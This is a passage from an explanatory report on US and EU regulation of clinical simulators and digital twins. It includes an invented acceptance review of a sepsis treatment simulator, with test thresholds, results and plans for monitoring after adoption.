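Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. The day after issuing it, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Developers now have less official advice on what clinical evidence to collect.

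Drug development has separate rules, which concern evidence about a drug rather than treatment decisions at the bedside. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline, explicitly covers disease-progression models and machine learning, and ties the amount of testing to model risk. The FDA's more specific guidance on AI in drug applications, which Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) summarises, was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026).

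### European rules

Under the European Union's medical device regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least a medium-risk device. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in the highest class, which would probably include a simulator that recommends vasopressor doses. An independent body then has to assess the device, including its clinical evidence.

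The EU's AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk. It requires risk management, suitable data, records of operation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

In its 2018 guideline on physiologically based pharmacokinetic models, the European Medicines Agency says the accuracy it expects depends on how much the regulatory decision relies on the model. It also says developers should discuss whether their assumptions are biologically plausible.

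### Do the rules require tests of physiological plausibility?

The FDA's 2023 guidance lists eight categories of evidence for a model's credibility. One is "emergent model behavior", meaning the model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody built into it. *Simulating cardiac fluid dynamics in the human heart* gives the example of a heart model that pumps harder when it fills with more blood, as real hearts do. For a sepsis simulator, a comparable result would be a heart rate that rises after blood loss, provided the developers had not programmed that response as a rule.

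Another category, model plausibility, covers the reasons for choosing the equations and assumptions, not the simulated trajectories. Developers don't have to supply every category, and the guidance excludes purely learned models. V&V 40 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. European device law and the AI Act set general requirements for safety and performance but don't specify a physiological test. So a hospital that wants to know how often a learned simulator breaks hard rules will probably have to ask the developer.

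It should also ask which simulated patients or rollouts the developer removed. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that researchers running a virtual trial can drop virtual patients who behave in non-physiological ways. Like rejecting rollouts, this can make a treatment look safer than it is.

### Hospitals are already investing

In November 2026, Vall d'Hebron Hospital in Barcelona announced plans to build digital replicas of patients' organs to simulate diseases and treatments. Xinhua's *Spanish hospital to develop human digital twins to predict disease progression* (2026) reports a budget of €11.7 million and a three-year schedule. In China, Qilu Hospital plans to spend 2.6 million yuan (about $387,000) on a system for virtual clinical trials, according to Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* (2026). Chinese regulators have also encouraged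 developers to use virtual patients before real trials.

These projects show demand, but they are still plans and provide no evidence that simulations improve care. Even Chen Huan, whose company sells virtual patients, told Yicai that the technology isn't ready for cancer or rare diseases. Hospitals that buy such systems will need a way to judge them.

### An acceptance review for a sepsis simulator

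In this invented example, a company offers a hospital a simulator for adults with septic shock. The simulator forecasts vital signs and laboratory values for 24 hours under different doses of fluid and norepinephrine, estimates the risk of death within 90 days for each option, and recommends the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The reviewers start with the model risk. A wrong dose can kill, and a doctor in an emergency has little time to weigh other evidence, so they rate the risk as high. They request:

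- a statement of which patients and decisions the simulator is for, and which patients it excludes, such as those on a heart-lung machine
- the full list of physiological rules, with units, sources and exceptions
- the simulator's raw output before any correction, and the number of discarded rollouts for each treatment
- the origin of the training data, and the time at which each item became available to staff
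- results for 4,000 patients from two hospitals that supplied no training data
- paired rollouts that differ only in the dose

They set the thresholds before seeing the results.

| Test | Threshold | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories that break a hard rule before correction | None in 30,000 independent rollouts | The true rate is then probably below 1 in 10,000, so fewer than 2% of comparisons using 200 rollouts would contain one | None |
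| Whole blood pressure courses inside the 90% band | 88% to 92%, at each hospital and in the sickest quarter | Among the 1,000 sickest patients, chance alone can shift the figure by about 2 points | 91% and 90%, but 79% in the sickest quarter |
| Predicted deaths in the sickest quarter | Within 3 points of the real rate | Chance alone can shift the real rate by about 3 points | 33% predicted, 41% real |
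| Rise in mean pressure after a set increase in norepinephrine | Between half and twice the rise measured during planned dose changes | A larger error could lead to a badly wrong dose | 2 mmHg predicted, 9 mmHg measured |
| Difference in deaths between less and more fluid | Between −4.4 and +2.6 points | This is the 95% confidence interval from CLOVERS, a real trial of 1,563 patients | −0.3 points |

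The simulator breaks no hard rule and agrees with the CLOVERS trial, but the reviewers reject it for use in recommending or comparing treatments. It understates the danger to the sickest patients, and its predictions barely change in response to norepinephrine. This weak response also makes the agreement with CLOVERS weaker evidence, because a simulator whose predictions didn't depend on treatment at all would predict a difference of zero and pass the same test.

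Some other findings would have stopped approval regardless of the scores, including a drug effect in the wrong direction without a known medical reason, test patients who also appeared in the training data, and a program that can't abstain. A refusal to share the uncorrected output would also have ended the review.

The reviewers allow the company to run the forecasts silently for six months while it fixes the faults. The company then has to repeat the tests on new patients, because it may have adjusted the simulator to fit the first 4,000. If the new version passes, the hospital can move on to a supervised study and then join a randomised trial.

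If the trial shows a benefit and the hospital adopts the simulator, the hospital continues to monitor it. The hospital logs every broken rule by treatment, and suspends a treatment option if an impossible trajectory reaches a doctor. It also checks how many of the last 500 patients' blood pressure courses stayed inside the 90% band, and investigates if the share drops below 85%. With a well-calibrated simulator, that would happen by chance in fewer than one check in 1,000. The hospital repeats the original tests whenever there is a new drug, a new type of monitor or a software update.

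A simulator can look inaccurate when doctors use its forecasts to improve care. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death under their current treatment, the doctors change the treatment, and only 30 die. Compared with the original forecast, the deaths would make the simulator seem too pessimistic, and retraining it to correct this could make it underestimate future patients' risk. The hospital should instead compare each outcome with the forecast for the treatment the patient received.
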